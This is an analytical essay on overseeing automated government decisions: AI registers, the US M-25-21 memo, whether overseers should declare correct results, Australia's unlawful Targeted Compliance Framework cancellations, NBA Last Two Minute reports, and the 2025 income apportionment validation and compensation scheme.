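Canada also publishes a register of federal AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research describing the register as visibility without contestability, because it lets people see that a system exists but gives them no way to challenge what the system did.

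US federal policy has changed more often. In December 2020, the government first required agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget also required notice to affected people, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, kept the lists, human oversight and appeal, but according to Gaikwad and colleagues it removed notice and the opt-out. People who aren't told that AI was involved will find it hard to appeal.

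M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, and stop using any that do not meet the minimum requirements unless they have granted a waiver. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. As in Europe, the duty to stop covers future use, so an agency could comply fully by switching off a faulty model without finding out whom it had refused while the model was in use.

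Written requirements can also go unmet. Gaikwad and colleagues cite an earlier review of 45 federal AI requirements, in which researchers could verify compliance from public records for fewer than 40%. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence, but outsiders couldn't tell.

### Is a finding without a remedy hollow?

The main objection to these findings is that they recognize a legal right without providing a remedy. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone described it as a general rule that where there is a legal right there is also a legal remedy. If an official body tells a woman that the state wrongly refused her a pension but that she still will not receive it, she may reasonably wonder what her right was worth. She could even be worse off than before, since she now knows that the refusal was wrong and that nobody will correct it.

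Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, raises a version of this objection about public trust. Abiri argues that people accept being governed by automated systems only if they can see the rules, follow the reasons and get a credible second look. That second look needs impartial reviewers, published timelines, and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". A finding that leaves the outcome alone can at most help fix the rules. Abiri's argument is about what makes people regard power as rightful, and it draws on research showing that people care about fair procedure as well as about winning. That research also gives some support to the other side, because an honest admission of error may be worth something to a person who gets nothing else. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this point, because being heard by a tribunal that might rule in your favour is different from being told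 that you were right but it is too late.

The usual reply is that such findings help prevent errors in later cases. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the aim of a reference as stopping an erroneous ruling from spreading to other courts, and the French surrogacy judgment governed later adoptions. Without such findings, a court or agency might have to either reverse a settled outcome or leave the error unmentioned, and many would leave it unmentioned. The reply is especially strong for coded rules, because correcting one line prevents the same error in every later case.

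The reply works best when leaving the outcome alone protects someone from the state. An acquitted defendant keeps their liberty, and an adopted child keeps a parent. Here the person whom the finding concerns does not want a remedy, so the objection hardly applies. It applies fully to wrongful refusals and debts, where the injured person gets no remedy while strangers get better decisions. Benefit to future claimants is a good reason to publish the finding, but it does not justify denying a remedy to the person who was wronged. That justification has to come from finality, the cost of reopening the decision, or the interests of someone else who has relied on it.

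The reply also depends on the finding reaching whoever makes the next decision. How often public bodies learn from such findings is an empirical question. Judges read the rulings of higher courts and have to take account of them, but a computer system keeps applying the old rule until somebody changes it, even if the department's lawyers have read the judgment. Gaikwad and colleagues have a useful test for this, called handoff specification. A commitment should name who will act and by when, and should identify the later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that will make it enforceable. For a flag on an automated decision, this would mean naming the official responsible for correcting the software or retraining the model, setting a deadline, and stating what will happen to new cases if the official misses it.

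## Whether an overseer should state the correct result

Once an overseer has found that a decision was wrong, people will want to know what it should have been. US unemployment investigators record the correct result even when nobody can change the payment. Stating it takes more knowledge than flagging an error, and brings the overseer closer to making the decision.

### From flag to substitution

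Suppose a benefit pays $400 a week, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $150. Elena earns $300, so she should get $325. The software still uses an old limit of $100 and pays her $300. An overseer that discovers this could do any of four things, if it has the power:

| Act | What the overseer does | What it needs to know | What changes for Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Finds that $300 was wrong | That the software used the wrong limit and this affected her | Nothing |
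| Declare | Adds that $325 was right | Her earnings and every other rule that affects the amount | Nothing |
| Reopen | Tells the agency to decide again | Enough to show that the first decision was unsound | She gets a new decision, which may or may not be better |
| Substitute | Sets the payment at $325 | The same as for declaring | The agency owes her $25 for that week |

Declaring the correct result takes as much knowledge as substituting it for the original decision, but no more legal power than flagging an error. It is therefore a natural role for an ombudsman, who can investigate but not give orders. Reopening a case takes legal power but much less knowledge, since the agency finds the answer.

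A declaration can turn into a substitution in practice. If the agency pays Elena another $25 as soon as the overseer names the figure, without reviewing the case, the overseer has made the decision. Elena gains from this, but another claimant, whom the agency had overpaid, might have her benefit cut because of a figure she had no chance to dispute, from a body whose findings she cannot appeal. The two acts stay separate if nothing changes until the agency has made its own decision, and if the agency can refuse to follow the overseer as long as it gives reasons. The agency will still be under some pressure, because refusing to pay a sum that an official body has published is embarrassing. Ombudsmen rely on that embarrassment, which does not legally bind the agency.

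### When a correct result exists

Elena's case has one right answer, $325, because everyone agrees on the facts and the rule leaves no choice. If a fact were in doubt, the overseer could still state the result conditionally, for example as $325 if she lives alone and $290 if she has a partner.

Suppose an agency uses a model to estimate the probability that each claimant has committed fraud, and investigates anyone who scores above 70%. Farid scores 78%, and the investigators establish that he did nothing wrong. Was it a mistake to investigate him?

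Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two meanings of "correct" that help here. Let y be 1 if the person really has the property that the decision-maker cares about, in this case having committed fraud, and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability of fraud given accurate facts x about the person, and let τ be the threshold. Then:

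- The *normatively correct* decision is y itself, so the agency acts against people who committed fraud and nobody else.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to act if p(x) > τ, which is all that the facts can justify.
- The *actual* decision is to act if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is whatever the records contain, right or wrong.

Investigating Farid was wrong by the first standard, because he was innocent, but it may have been right by the second. If the scores are accurate, 22 of every 100 people who score 78% are innocent, and the agency accepted that risk when it chose its threshold. An auditor who said the agency should have left Farid alone would be relying on a fact nobody knew at the time.

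The auditor may be able to say what the score should have been. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. The first is false data. If Farid's 78% depended on an outdated address, and the right address gives 55%, the auditor can declare that the agency had no reason to investigate him under its own policy, assuming the model is sound. The second is evidence the model ignored, such as an employer's letter explaining an odd payment. The third, which they call predictive multiplicity, is disagreement about the person among models with equally good support. Suppose an auditor trains ten such models and five of them put Farid below 70%. That would justify flagging the decision, since the agency had no good basis for preferring the model that gave him 78%, but it would not justify declaring a correct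 result, because nothing shows which five models are right.

These definitions take the decision-maker's aims and threshold as given. A public auditor often can't, because a threshold can itself be unlawful. The model may also predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote point out that developers who cannot measure what they care about use something measurable instead, such as the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's need for it. A "fraud" model trained on cases where investigators found an overpayment may predict overpayments accurately but fraud poorly, because many overpayments are honest mistakes.

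In other cases the right answer is clear but enforcing it would hurt someone. Suppose a council ranks applicants for a flat by points, and its software leaves out the points for Hugo's disability. Grace comes first by mistake and has now lived in the flat for two years. Her reliance on the decision is a good reason not to evict her, but it doesn't affect who should have come first. The overseer can declare that Hugo should have, and the council might then offer him the next suitable flat. But the overseer should not say that Hugo would now be living in Grace's home, because the correct ranking doesn't settle that. He might have viewed the flat and turned it down, or failed a later check.

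### Australia: a choice that nobody made

The hardest cases for an overseer are those where the law gave an official a choice but no official made it. In Australia, many people who receive unemployment payments must search for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018 a largely automated system of coded rules, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has recorded demerits against people who miss a task without a valid reason. Someone with enough demerits enters the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

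Before April 2022, officials had to impose these penalties on anyone who persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The government explained that a penalty might serve no purpose or be the wrong response, for example if a person missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

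Nobody changed the software. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and if the official recorded none, the system cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system kept officials from exercising the new discretion and that the officials did not consider it either. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had asked for the amendment. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and that the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

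The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

The Ombudsman could find all 985 cancellations contrary to law without deciding which payments an official would have chosen not to cancel. The files could not show this, but compensation depended on it. Limits on back payments left no practical remedy under social security law, so the department used a federal scheme for losses caused by defective administration. The scheme aims to put people in the position they would have been in without the error. In Elena's case that would take one subtraction, but here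 the department had to try to work out what an official would have done.

DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration* set out how reviewers decided whether to compensate people. Reviewers accepted in every case that the administration had been defective. They then asked whether an official who used the discretion properly would probably not have cancelled the payment. They considered circumstances such as illness, violence, unsafe housing, poor literacy and paid work, including facts that emerged only later. If so, the department paid four weeks' benefit at the person's previous rate. If the files did not support compensation, the department invited the person to send more information and reviewed the case again. People whose payments an official would probably have cancelled even with proper use of the discretion got nothing from this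 process, although they could make a separate claim.

Under the procedures, a discretion leaves an "area of decisional freedom" in which reasonable people can reach different conclusions. The test nevertheless allows only a yes or a no. Suppose 100 people each had a 40% chance that an official would have let them keep their payments. Under the test, the department would pay none of them, although about 40 would have kept their payments. If the chance had been 60%, the department would pay all 100, including about 40 who would have lost their payments lawfully. The department can't identify the 40 people in either group. It could instead pay each person in proportion to the chance they lost, or pay everybody in full because each was entitled to a decision they never got.

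By 1 December 2025 the department had made 651 recommendations for compensation, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. By the department's own estimate, then, roughly two-thirds of those affected would probably have kept their payments. This gives some idea of how much the missing discretion mattered, though the estimate comes from the department that made the mistake.

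The Ombudsman considered this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People whose payments might have ended anyway had still lost them unlawfully, with immediate consequences for food and rent. The department had also left them to find old information after a three-year delay that was not their fault. It did not tell people in its first letter when or why it had unlawfully cancelled their payments, or in its final letter how much they would get. The Ombudsman recommended that the department invite people to describe all their losses, including distress, before deciding on compensation. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

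In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced a new process covering more kinds of unlawful cancellation. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, the department will admit fault, invite people to claim if there is any doubt about their eligibility, ask for as little evidence as it can, and consider distress and other losses from the start. The first invitations were due to go out in October 2026. The principles leave open whether reviewers will still ask what an official would have decided, which may be impractical for large numbers of cases. Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights body quoted in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), estimates that the system illegally cancelled the payments of roughly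 310,000 people. This is the group's own estimate and includes other types of cancellation, but even a tenth of it would mean reconstructing 31,000 decisions from old files.

The overseer could still have stated the correct procedure for the 985 cases, which was to ask the official whether to cancel after the official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. A programmer would also need to know this to repair the system. DEWR now plans to resume these cancellations in early 2027, with human involvement in the decision.

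### Reasons to declare the result

Stating the correct result shows whether the error changed the outcome. The same faulty software might have handled the claims of all 10,000 people on Elena's benefit, but anyone who earned $100 or less lost nothing, because their payment is the same under the old limit and the new one. Working out each correct payment identifies the people the error harmed and lets the agency and the claimant check the overseer's reasoning.

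Stating the correct result also shows how large the error was. If 4,000 of the 10,000 earned more than $150 and lost $25 each, the agency underpaid them by $100,000 a week. The count of wrong decisions would be the same if each person had lost 25 cents, so legislators deciding whether to pay for a repair also need the amount.

Compensation usually requires someone to state the correct result in some form, because it is meant to put a person in the position they should have been in. If the overseer declines to do this, the agency that made the mistake has to, as happened in Australia. The agency may know the files better, but it also pays the compensation, so it has more reason than an independent overseer to conclude that the result would have been the same without the mistake.

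Developers find the correct result more useful than a finding that the original was wrong. They can test the repaired software by checking that it pays $325 on Elena's file. If they knew only that $300 was wrong, a program that paid her $310 would also pass. If the system is a trained model, developers can use corrected results as training data, but they need to be more careful. If reviewers have guessed how officials would have used their discretion, the new model will learn the reviewers' habits and apply them as though they were law.

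### Objections and replies

An overseer should state the correct result when the facts are clear, even if it can't do so in every case. In some cases, especially old ones, it may lack the facts to give a single figure. It can then give a range or a conditional answer, or say that it cannot determine the result.

The overseer may also lack the authority to state the correct result. Where the law leaves a choice to an official, the overseer's preference is no more correct than the official's would have been, and publishing it suggests that it is. This objection seems largely right in a case like the Australian one. But sometimes only one decision is lawful, even where the official has discretion. If a man missed his appointment because he was unconscious in hospital, and the system cancelled his payment anyway, no reasonable official could have agreed with the cancellation. German lawyers call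 this the reduction of discretion to zero. An overseer can state the correct result in such cases and, in the others, say only that the official should have considered the question.

Declaring a result can be unfair when the people concerned have had no chance to speak. Elena may know that her recorded earnings are wrong too. The official who handled her case may have a good explanation, and Grace might prefer that her neighbours not learn how she got her flat. The usual solution is to send a draft to those affected, give them time to reply, and leave names out of what the overseer publishes. This slows the audit and may be excessive when the declaration is a calculation in a confidential file, but fairness requires at least this much when the declaration implies that somebody lied or was careless. The Australian department let people respond only after a first review had gone against them,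 so they had to argue against a conclusion the reviewers had already reached.

Even careful auditors can flag many decisions by mistake. Adding a supposedly correct result to a mistaken flag could make matters worse, because a precise figure sounds authoritative. But a figure is also easier to check. If the auditor writes that Elena should have received $345, anyone with the rule and her payslip can show if that is wrong, whereas a flag alone gives them little to test. Guesses about how someone should have used their discretion can't be checked this way, so they need a second reviewer and a way for the person affected to challenge them.

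The last worry is that stating the correct result will lead to litigation. If the agency says $300 and the overseer says $325, Elena has an official document to take to a lawyer, and so do the 3,999 others. An overseer can reduce the confusion by stating that the original decision remains in force and that the declaration creates no right to payment. Legislation can go further, as France does when it bars the parties from relying on a judgment annulled in the interest of the law. But some of these claims would be justified, and people should be able to make them. The cost of paying 4,000 people what they lost comes from the error rather than from the declaration. Withholding the correct result would not prevent disputes either, because someone who knows that a decision was wrong, but not by how much, may have to start a case to find out.

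### Basketball: the right call and the same score

Since March 2015, the National Basketball Association has published what referees should have called in close games, without changing the outcomes. Its Last Two Minute reports cover ["all calls and material non-calls"]() in the final two minutes and any overtime.

The Washington Times (2015) reported the league's announcement, which presented the reports as a step towards transparency. A game counts as close if the teams are within five points of each other with two minutes left. Reviewers label each play as a correct call, a correct non-call, an incorrect call or an incorrect non-call, so anyone can see what the referee should have done, but the score stands. Referees' decisions are human, but the question of whether to publish the right answer is the same for automated ones.

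The league never declares a correct score, and it has no way to calculate one. If a referee misses a foul with 90 seconds left, the report can establish that the player should have had two free throws, but not whether he would have made them or how the teams would then have played. As with Hugo's place on the housing list, the right answer covers only one step, not everything that would have followed.

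Because the league labels every play it reviews, outsiders can calculate error rates. The Pudding's *NBA Last Two Minute Report* (2017), which was updated after publication, covered 26,822 plays from 1,476 games by June 2018. Referees had got 2,197 of them wrong, about 8.2%, or roughly three mistakes in every two games. An earlier analysis of the league's reports by the referees' union, NBRA's *NBA Referees Near Officiating Perfection* (2015), put the accuracy of whistled calls at over 97%. The two figures cover different periods, and the union counted only plays where a referee blew the whistle, which excludes fouls that referees missed. Both rates also depend on which plays the league includes. If reviewers listed more of the non-calls that were obviously correct, the overall error rate would fall without any improvement in refereeing.

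A year after celebrating that figure, the union asked the league to stop publishing the reports. In a statement reproduced by Scouting the Refs (2016), it objected that transparency "does nothing to change the outcome of the game" and encourages hostility towards referees. It also argued that some teams used the reports to stir up fans and seek better treatment, and that referees who worry about statistics lose sight of the game. If the league continued, the union wanted it to name the reviewers and their qualifications, apply the same interpretations that it gives referees, and allow appeals against findings. People raise much the same objections to declared results in government: the wrong reviewer, no hearing, and no remedy for the reviewer's mistakes.

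Some players and coaches agreed. Dwyane Wade, then of the Miami Heat, complained that the report leaves out much earlier events that a call in the last two minutes may depend on. Gregg Popovich, who coached San Antonio, found the practice odd and frustrating because nobody could do anything about the errors, but he thought it was always good to admit them.

Having two official answers led to a dispute in March 2018, after the league's reviewers marked a referee wrong for not calling a five-second violation. According to NBC Sports, the union replied that it had timed the play with a stopwatch and found it within a couple of tenths of a second of the limit, and that no human could be so exact. The league, in a rare step, publicly called a union claim "not accurate". On the five-second call, both sides could have been right. The player may have held the ball too long, and the referee may still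 have made the best decision possible without a stopwatch. Reviewers can't make that distinction in a report with only one label for "incorrect". The US unemployment auditors avoid this problem by recording separately whether the agency could have detected the error.

There is some evidence that publication changes how referees behave. *Officially Transparent*, by Cardazzi and Rodriguez, used gaps in the public record, where the league had withheld evaluations it was supposed to release. It found that referees blew the whistle significantly less often when the league released everything. That could mean fewer wrong calls or more unpunished fouls, and whistle frequency alone cannot distinguish the two. If a wrong whistle attracts more anger than a missed foul, referees have a reason to call fewer fouls. A benefits official who expects auditors to publish corrections might similarly lean towards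 whichever mistake gets less attention.

Researchers have also used the declared calls to look for patterns that no single report would reveal. Belasen, Belasen and Olbrecht (2025), in *With the Game on the (Betting) Line*, found that the share of incorrect calls differed significantly between games that bookmakers expected to be close and games with a clear favourite. But publicity can work without declared results. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* reports that racial bias among NBA referees persisted until May 2007, when the media widely covered a statistical study of it, and then disappeared. The publicised study did not rule on individual calls. The change may have come from the referees, players adjusting to the news or pressure from the league, so it is hard to know what an agency would have to copy.

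Basketball is a favourable setting for stating the correct result. Reviewers have video of the play, a detailed rulebook and only a day's delay, and they work for the organisation that makes the rules. They still face arguments about standards and qualifications, which suggests that a public auditor with a thin file from 2019 should expect more such arguments.

### Where each side's case is strongest

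The case for stating the correct result is strongest when the facts are agreed and the rule allows only one answer, especially if the same code affected many people and somebody can still use the figure to pay compensation or repair the system. In Elena's case, the overseer has to work out most of the answer just to show that she lost money. Withholding the figure at that point would not spare her anything and would mainly help the agency.

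The case against stating the correct result is strongest when that result depends on a prediction or on a choice that the law left to somebody else. It is also stronger if the statement would expose or accuse a person who has had no chance to reply. If an auditor announced that an official would have cancelled a woman's payment anyway, for example, she could lose compensation because of a guess she had no way to disprove.

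In many cases, one step has a right answer and the next does not. The overseer can then state the correct result for the first step, for example that Hugo should have ranked first, that Farid's score should have used his current address, or that the Australian system should have asked an official before it cancelled anything. The overseer should leave open whether Hugo would have taken the flat, unless it has evidence.

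## Remedies that leave the decision standing

The agency or the legislature can help Elena even if the original decision stays in force. An overseer's declaration that she should have received $325 a week does not by itself get her any money. Suppose the software underpaid her by $25 a week for 40 weeks, a total of $1,000. Suppose also that another claimant, Ines, received the correct $325 a week, but the agency later reviewed her payments using the same outdated earnings limit and told her to repay $1,000.

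| Remedy | What the agency or legislature does | What it means for Elena and Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | Fixes the system or future payments and leaves past decisions alone | Elena gets $325 from next week, but not the missing $1,000 |
| Notice | Tells people about the error and invites them to ask for reopening | Either woman can ask for a new decision, if the letter reaches her |
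| Apology | Admits fault | An acknowledgement, but no money |
| Compensation | Pays for the loss without changing the decision | Elena could get $1,000, and perhaps more if the shortfall caused other losses |
| Waiver | Permanently gives up the right to collect a debt | Ines no longer has to pay, but Elena gains nothing |
| Retrospective validation | Passes a law treating the unlawful decisions as lawful | Elena was never underpaid in law, and Ines owes the $1,000 |

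Forward correction stops the error from spreading but does nothing for people who have already left the benefit. Notifying people costs little and can lead to a new decision, but only for those who receive the letter, understand it and still have the papers to support a request. An apology often comes with another remedy. In Mr D's case, the Ombudsman also recommended advice on claiming compensation. An agency can compensate everyone with a flat sum instead of working out each person's loss, but the sum will be too much for some and too little for others.

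A waiver protects people with debts more than a write-off or a pause does. According to a Parliamentary Library digest (Parliament of Australia, 2025), an agency that writes off a debt stops collecting it but can start again if the person's circumstances change. A pause gives even less protection. In *Addressing income apportionment*, Services Australia warned people with paused debts that a pause "doesn't mean we've waived your debt". But a waiver doesn't help someone who has already paid unless it comes with a refund.

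Retrospective validation mainly protects the agency, so a legislature that chooses it may offer the people affected something in return. Australia's Parliament did so in 2025, when it validated a method of calculating debts that officials had used unlawfully for about 30 years.

### How income apportionment worked

Services Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight and reduces them as the recipient's earnings rise. Until December 2020, the law required it to count earnings in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" them. But employers' pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights, and many payslips didn't show which days the person had worked. When officials reviewed old payments, they therefore spread the pay evenly over the pay period, a practice called income apportionment.

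Suppose a payslip shows $700 for 14 days, of which six fall in one benefit fortnight and eight in the next. Apportionment spreads the pay evenly at $50 a day, which puts $300 in the first fortnight and $400 in the second. If the person did all the work in the last week, the whole $700 belongs in the second.

Moving income between fortnights can change the total benefit. The same effect occurs with Elena's weekly benefit, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 that week. If she earns $150 in each of two weeks, she loses nothing, but if an official's averaging puts $200 in one week and $100 in the other, she loses $25. Averaging can also help her. If she earned $200 and $100, treating this as $150 a week would save her $25.

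The Parliamentary Library gives the example of a single person with no children and a casual job who received JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit. Based on her actual earnings, she was entitled to $526.50 over two fortnights. When her earnings were apportioned, the total was $463.80, so a review using this method would have found an overpayment of $62.70 when there was none.

Apportionment was a fixed formula rather than machine learning, and it was less automated than Robodebt because officials applied it during reviews. Klapdor explains in *Miscalculation* that Robodebt averaged income data from the tax office, whereas apportionment relied on evidence such as payslips. The case is still relevant to automated decisions because officials applied the same wrong rule to millions of debts.

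A law meant to simplify income reporting corrected the practice for future decisions by accident. From 7 December 2020, it required officials to count pay when the employer paid it, so they no longer needed to apportion. The agencies had begun to face questions about the practice only that October, at a Senate hearing. The Ombudsman publicly found it unlawful in August 2023. Officials later told senators that the practice went back to at least 1991, and that they had not determined when or why it began.

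### The size of the error

The Department of Social Services' options analysis, *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), estimated that apportionment might have affected 5.5 million debts incurred by about 3 million people. The debts totalled $4.4 billion, which is their full value, not the amount of the error. Half were for $330 or less. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid about 97% of them.

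Services Australia examined a sample of 970 debts involving employment income. Officials had used apportionment in 614 of these, or 63%. It had enough evidence to recalculate 409 of them using a method that the courts later accepted:

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, but still something to pay | 243 | 59% |
| Reduced to zero or below | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
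| No change | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than $100. The Parliament of Australia digest reproduces a slightly different summary of the same exercise, with an average fall of about $194 and an average rise of about $180. If the sample represents all 5.5 million debts, the government set roughly 2.3 million of them too high, by about $450 million in total, and another 1.1 million too low, by about $190 million.

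These totals are rough. The sample excluded debts from before 2003 as well as family and child care payments, and a third of the affected debts lacked the evidence for a recalculation. Only about 5% of the recalculations used the exact days when people earned the money. Most counted earnings in the fortnight when the employer paid them.

### The government's six options

The Department of Social Services compared six responses. Senior officials scored each response from −3 to +3 on how fair and how timely it would be for six groups: people whose debts were calculated using apportionment, people whose debts might have been but were not, other benefit recipients, employers and banks, community organisations, and the wider public. For each response, they averaged the two scores for each group and added up the six averages.

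| Option | What it would mean | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | About 160,000 paused debts and reviews stay paused indefinitely | −3 |
| Waive all | The government cancels all 5.5 million debts and refunds what people paid | −1 |
| Recalculate all | Officials check every debt by hand and correct those that used apportionment | −8 |
| Validate | Parliament makes the old method lawful | +1 |
| Validate and partly waive | As above, with up to $200 off each paused debt | +1 |
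| Validate and pay | As above, with a payment for people who apply | +2 |

Recalculation came last for good reasons. A simple debt would take about 7.5 hours to recalculate and a complex one about 30. Even if all 3.5 million debts that probably used apportionment were simple, recalculating them would take about 26 million hours, or roughly 15,000 years of full-time work, and the error in each debt was often less than $100. Services Australia would also have to ask employers for payslips from two decades ago, and some of those employers no longer exist.

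A full waiver would avoid most of this work, but the government would have to return about $4 billion. Some of that would go to people whose debts had been calculated without apportionment or set too low. In more than 90% of the recalculated cases, the person still owed something. The department also thought a waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay other debts to the government. It estimated that processing the refunds would take thousands of staff several years, because many people had moved or changed banks.

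The total scores are a weaker measure of fairness to people with affected debts than they appear. On fairness to this group, officials rated the full waiver +3, the chosen option +2 and validation alone −1. The waiver ranked below the chosen option mainly because of its scores for speed and for its effects on everyone else. Yet the payment scheme received a positive score for timeliness even though Services Australia might not finish processing applications until June 2029. The scoring also gave each group equal weight, so a burden on banks counted as much as an injustice to someone who had paid a debt they never owed.

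*Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), a review by the Office of Impact Analysis, the government's own checking body, rated the analysis "adequate", the second-lowest of four grades. To count as good practice, the analysis needed more detailed cost and benefit figures, more discussion of stakeholders' comments and a fuller plan for evaluating the result.

### What the 2025 Act changed

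Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* became law on 4 December 2025. Under the Act, what officials did before the change is not invalid "merely because" they apportioned income. The validation covers earnings from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020 and applies even where it affects people's existing rights. It does not cover other mistakes, such as an official entering the wrong wage.

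Validation goes further than leaving a wrong decision in place, because it makes the decision legally correct. When US unemployment investigators enter code 13, they leave the payment alone but record that it was wrong. In Australia, by contrast, an apportioned debt is now correct in law if it contains no other error. Services Australia still tells people that the practice was inconsistent with the law at the time, but this is no longer a ground of appeal.

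The Act still lets people sue in the Federal Court if they already had a right to sue under the general law, rather than under social security legislation. This probably includes some claims to recover money that the government collected unlawfully. One likely reason for the exception is that Australia's constitution requires fair terms when the Commonwealth acquires property, which can include a right to sue. Few people would sue alone over $100, so these claims are mainly useful if many people bring them together.

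Officials who calculate a debt for the old period must now use the following order:

1. If the evidence shows in which benefit fortnight the person earned the money, they count it there.
2. If it shows only the pay period, they apportion the income.
3. If it shows neither, they count the income in the fortnight when the person received it.

This matters most for people whose cases the agency had put on hold. It had paused collection of about 148,000 debts, and had also paused 16,000 reviews, 6,000 requests for an explanation and about 87,000 possible overpayments that it had not yet turned into debts. The government planned to restart this work using the new rules. Someone who asked for a review in 2021 because the agency had apportioned her income could therefore wait four years and then have an official apportion it again, which the new rules would make lawful.

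Litigation over the old law continued after the Act. Matthew Chaplin, who had disputed his debt, asked the High Court to decide how officials should have counted income. In June 2026 the court unanimously preferred the department's interpretation, according to *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (Lye, 2026). The ruling supported the department's proposed method for recalculating debts without apportionment, but did not make past apportionment lawful. Parliament had by then replaced that method for new calculations.

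The Act also waived some debts automatically. On 20 March 2026, the government lost the right to collect possible debts of less than $250 that Services Australia had on record but had not yet raised, apart from child care subsidy debts. Ministers expected this and related changes to remove around 1.2 million cases from the backlog in 2025–26, including cases that did not involve apportionment. The people concerned did not have to apply or even know they might have owed money.

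### Payments of up to $600

People with apportioned debts do have to apply. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out these payments for each eligible debt:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 | The full debt |
| $200 to $1,999 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $4,999 | $400 |
| $5,000 or more | $600 |

The debt must relate at least partly to the period from 20 September 2003 to 6 December 2020. Nobody recalculates it, so people whose debts were too low because of apportionment can also receive a payment. The $200 payment is twice the median change in the sample, so it probably exceeds the error for most people. But someone who paid $1,500 and should have paid nothing also gets $200. In the sample, 29 debts disappeared on recalculation, so such cases are probably uncommon but not rare.

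Paying people per debt also produces odd results. In an example from the Parliament of Australia digest, a person with five $300 debts could receive $1,000, while a person with one $15,000 debt gets $600.

A person who accepts a payment releases the government from any claim over apportionment of that debt, cannot join a class action about it, and agrees not to seek other compensation for it. Applying does not affect the right to have the debt reviewed, and applicants can turn down the offer once they see it.

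The payment does not cancel the debt. CSMC (2026), an organisation for single mothers, warns in a factsheet that Services Australia may ask people to start repaying again. Someone with a paused debt of $7,880, the average for that group, could receive $600 and still owe the full amount.

Applications to the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027. The Department of Social Services' guide for decision-makers, which has the same name, allows another year if special circumstances prevented someone from applying. The department had forecast that about 900,000 people would apply for 1.6 million debts, and that around 595,000 of those debts would be ineligible because they had not used apportionment. Services Australia had started sending out results when it last updated its page on the scheme, on 4 September 2026, but the page gave no figures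 for applications or payments. The forecast is therefore the main indication of uptake, though the Parliamentary Library found it unclear how the department had produced it.

### Is the settlement fair?

The age of the records is a strong argument against recalculating every debt, but not against a waiver, which requires no old payslips. The government rejected a waiver on other grounds, citing the cost and the fact that most people would still have owed money.

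Ministers also stressed how small the errors were. Gallagher, then the minister responsible for Services Australia, pointed out that up to a third of those affected had ended up with a lower debt. The sample supports this, but it also shows that about twice as many ended up with a higher debt. The average also doesn't show that some people owed nothing. And $100 matters more to someone living on unemployment benefit than to the average taxpayer.

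Iain Anderson (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, made the strongest reply on fairness in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*. He had suggested in 2023 that a large-scale waiver might be the fairest solution. He rejected the comparison with people who had to repay other debts, because the government had calculated those debts lawfully. It can be fair to treat someone better because the state broke the law in their case and then left them in doubt for years.

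Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, objected that validation denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered. People can still ask for a review, but the reviewer may now have to use the method they object to. Anglicare also worried that people on low incomes would feel they had to accept whatever the scheme offered. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, wanted the government to waive outstanding and paused debts, increase payments, allow more time to apply and require minimal proof. These proposals would cost much less than refunding all $4.4 billion, because only a small fraction of the debts were still outstanding.

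The government's package was far cheaper than a full waiver. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025) put the package's cost at $286.4 million over four years, including administration. The department's analysis does not cover the option of paying people without also validating the old decisions. Under that approach, most of the debts would have stood, since most people had repaid them and probably didn't know about the error. The few who did appeal could have had their debts recalculated lawfully. But officials would have had to keep doing slow recalculations for anyone who asked, and a well-publicised payment scheme might have prompted a great many people to ask.

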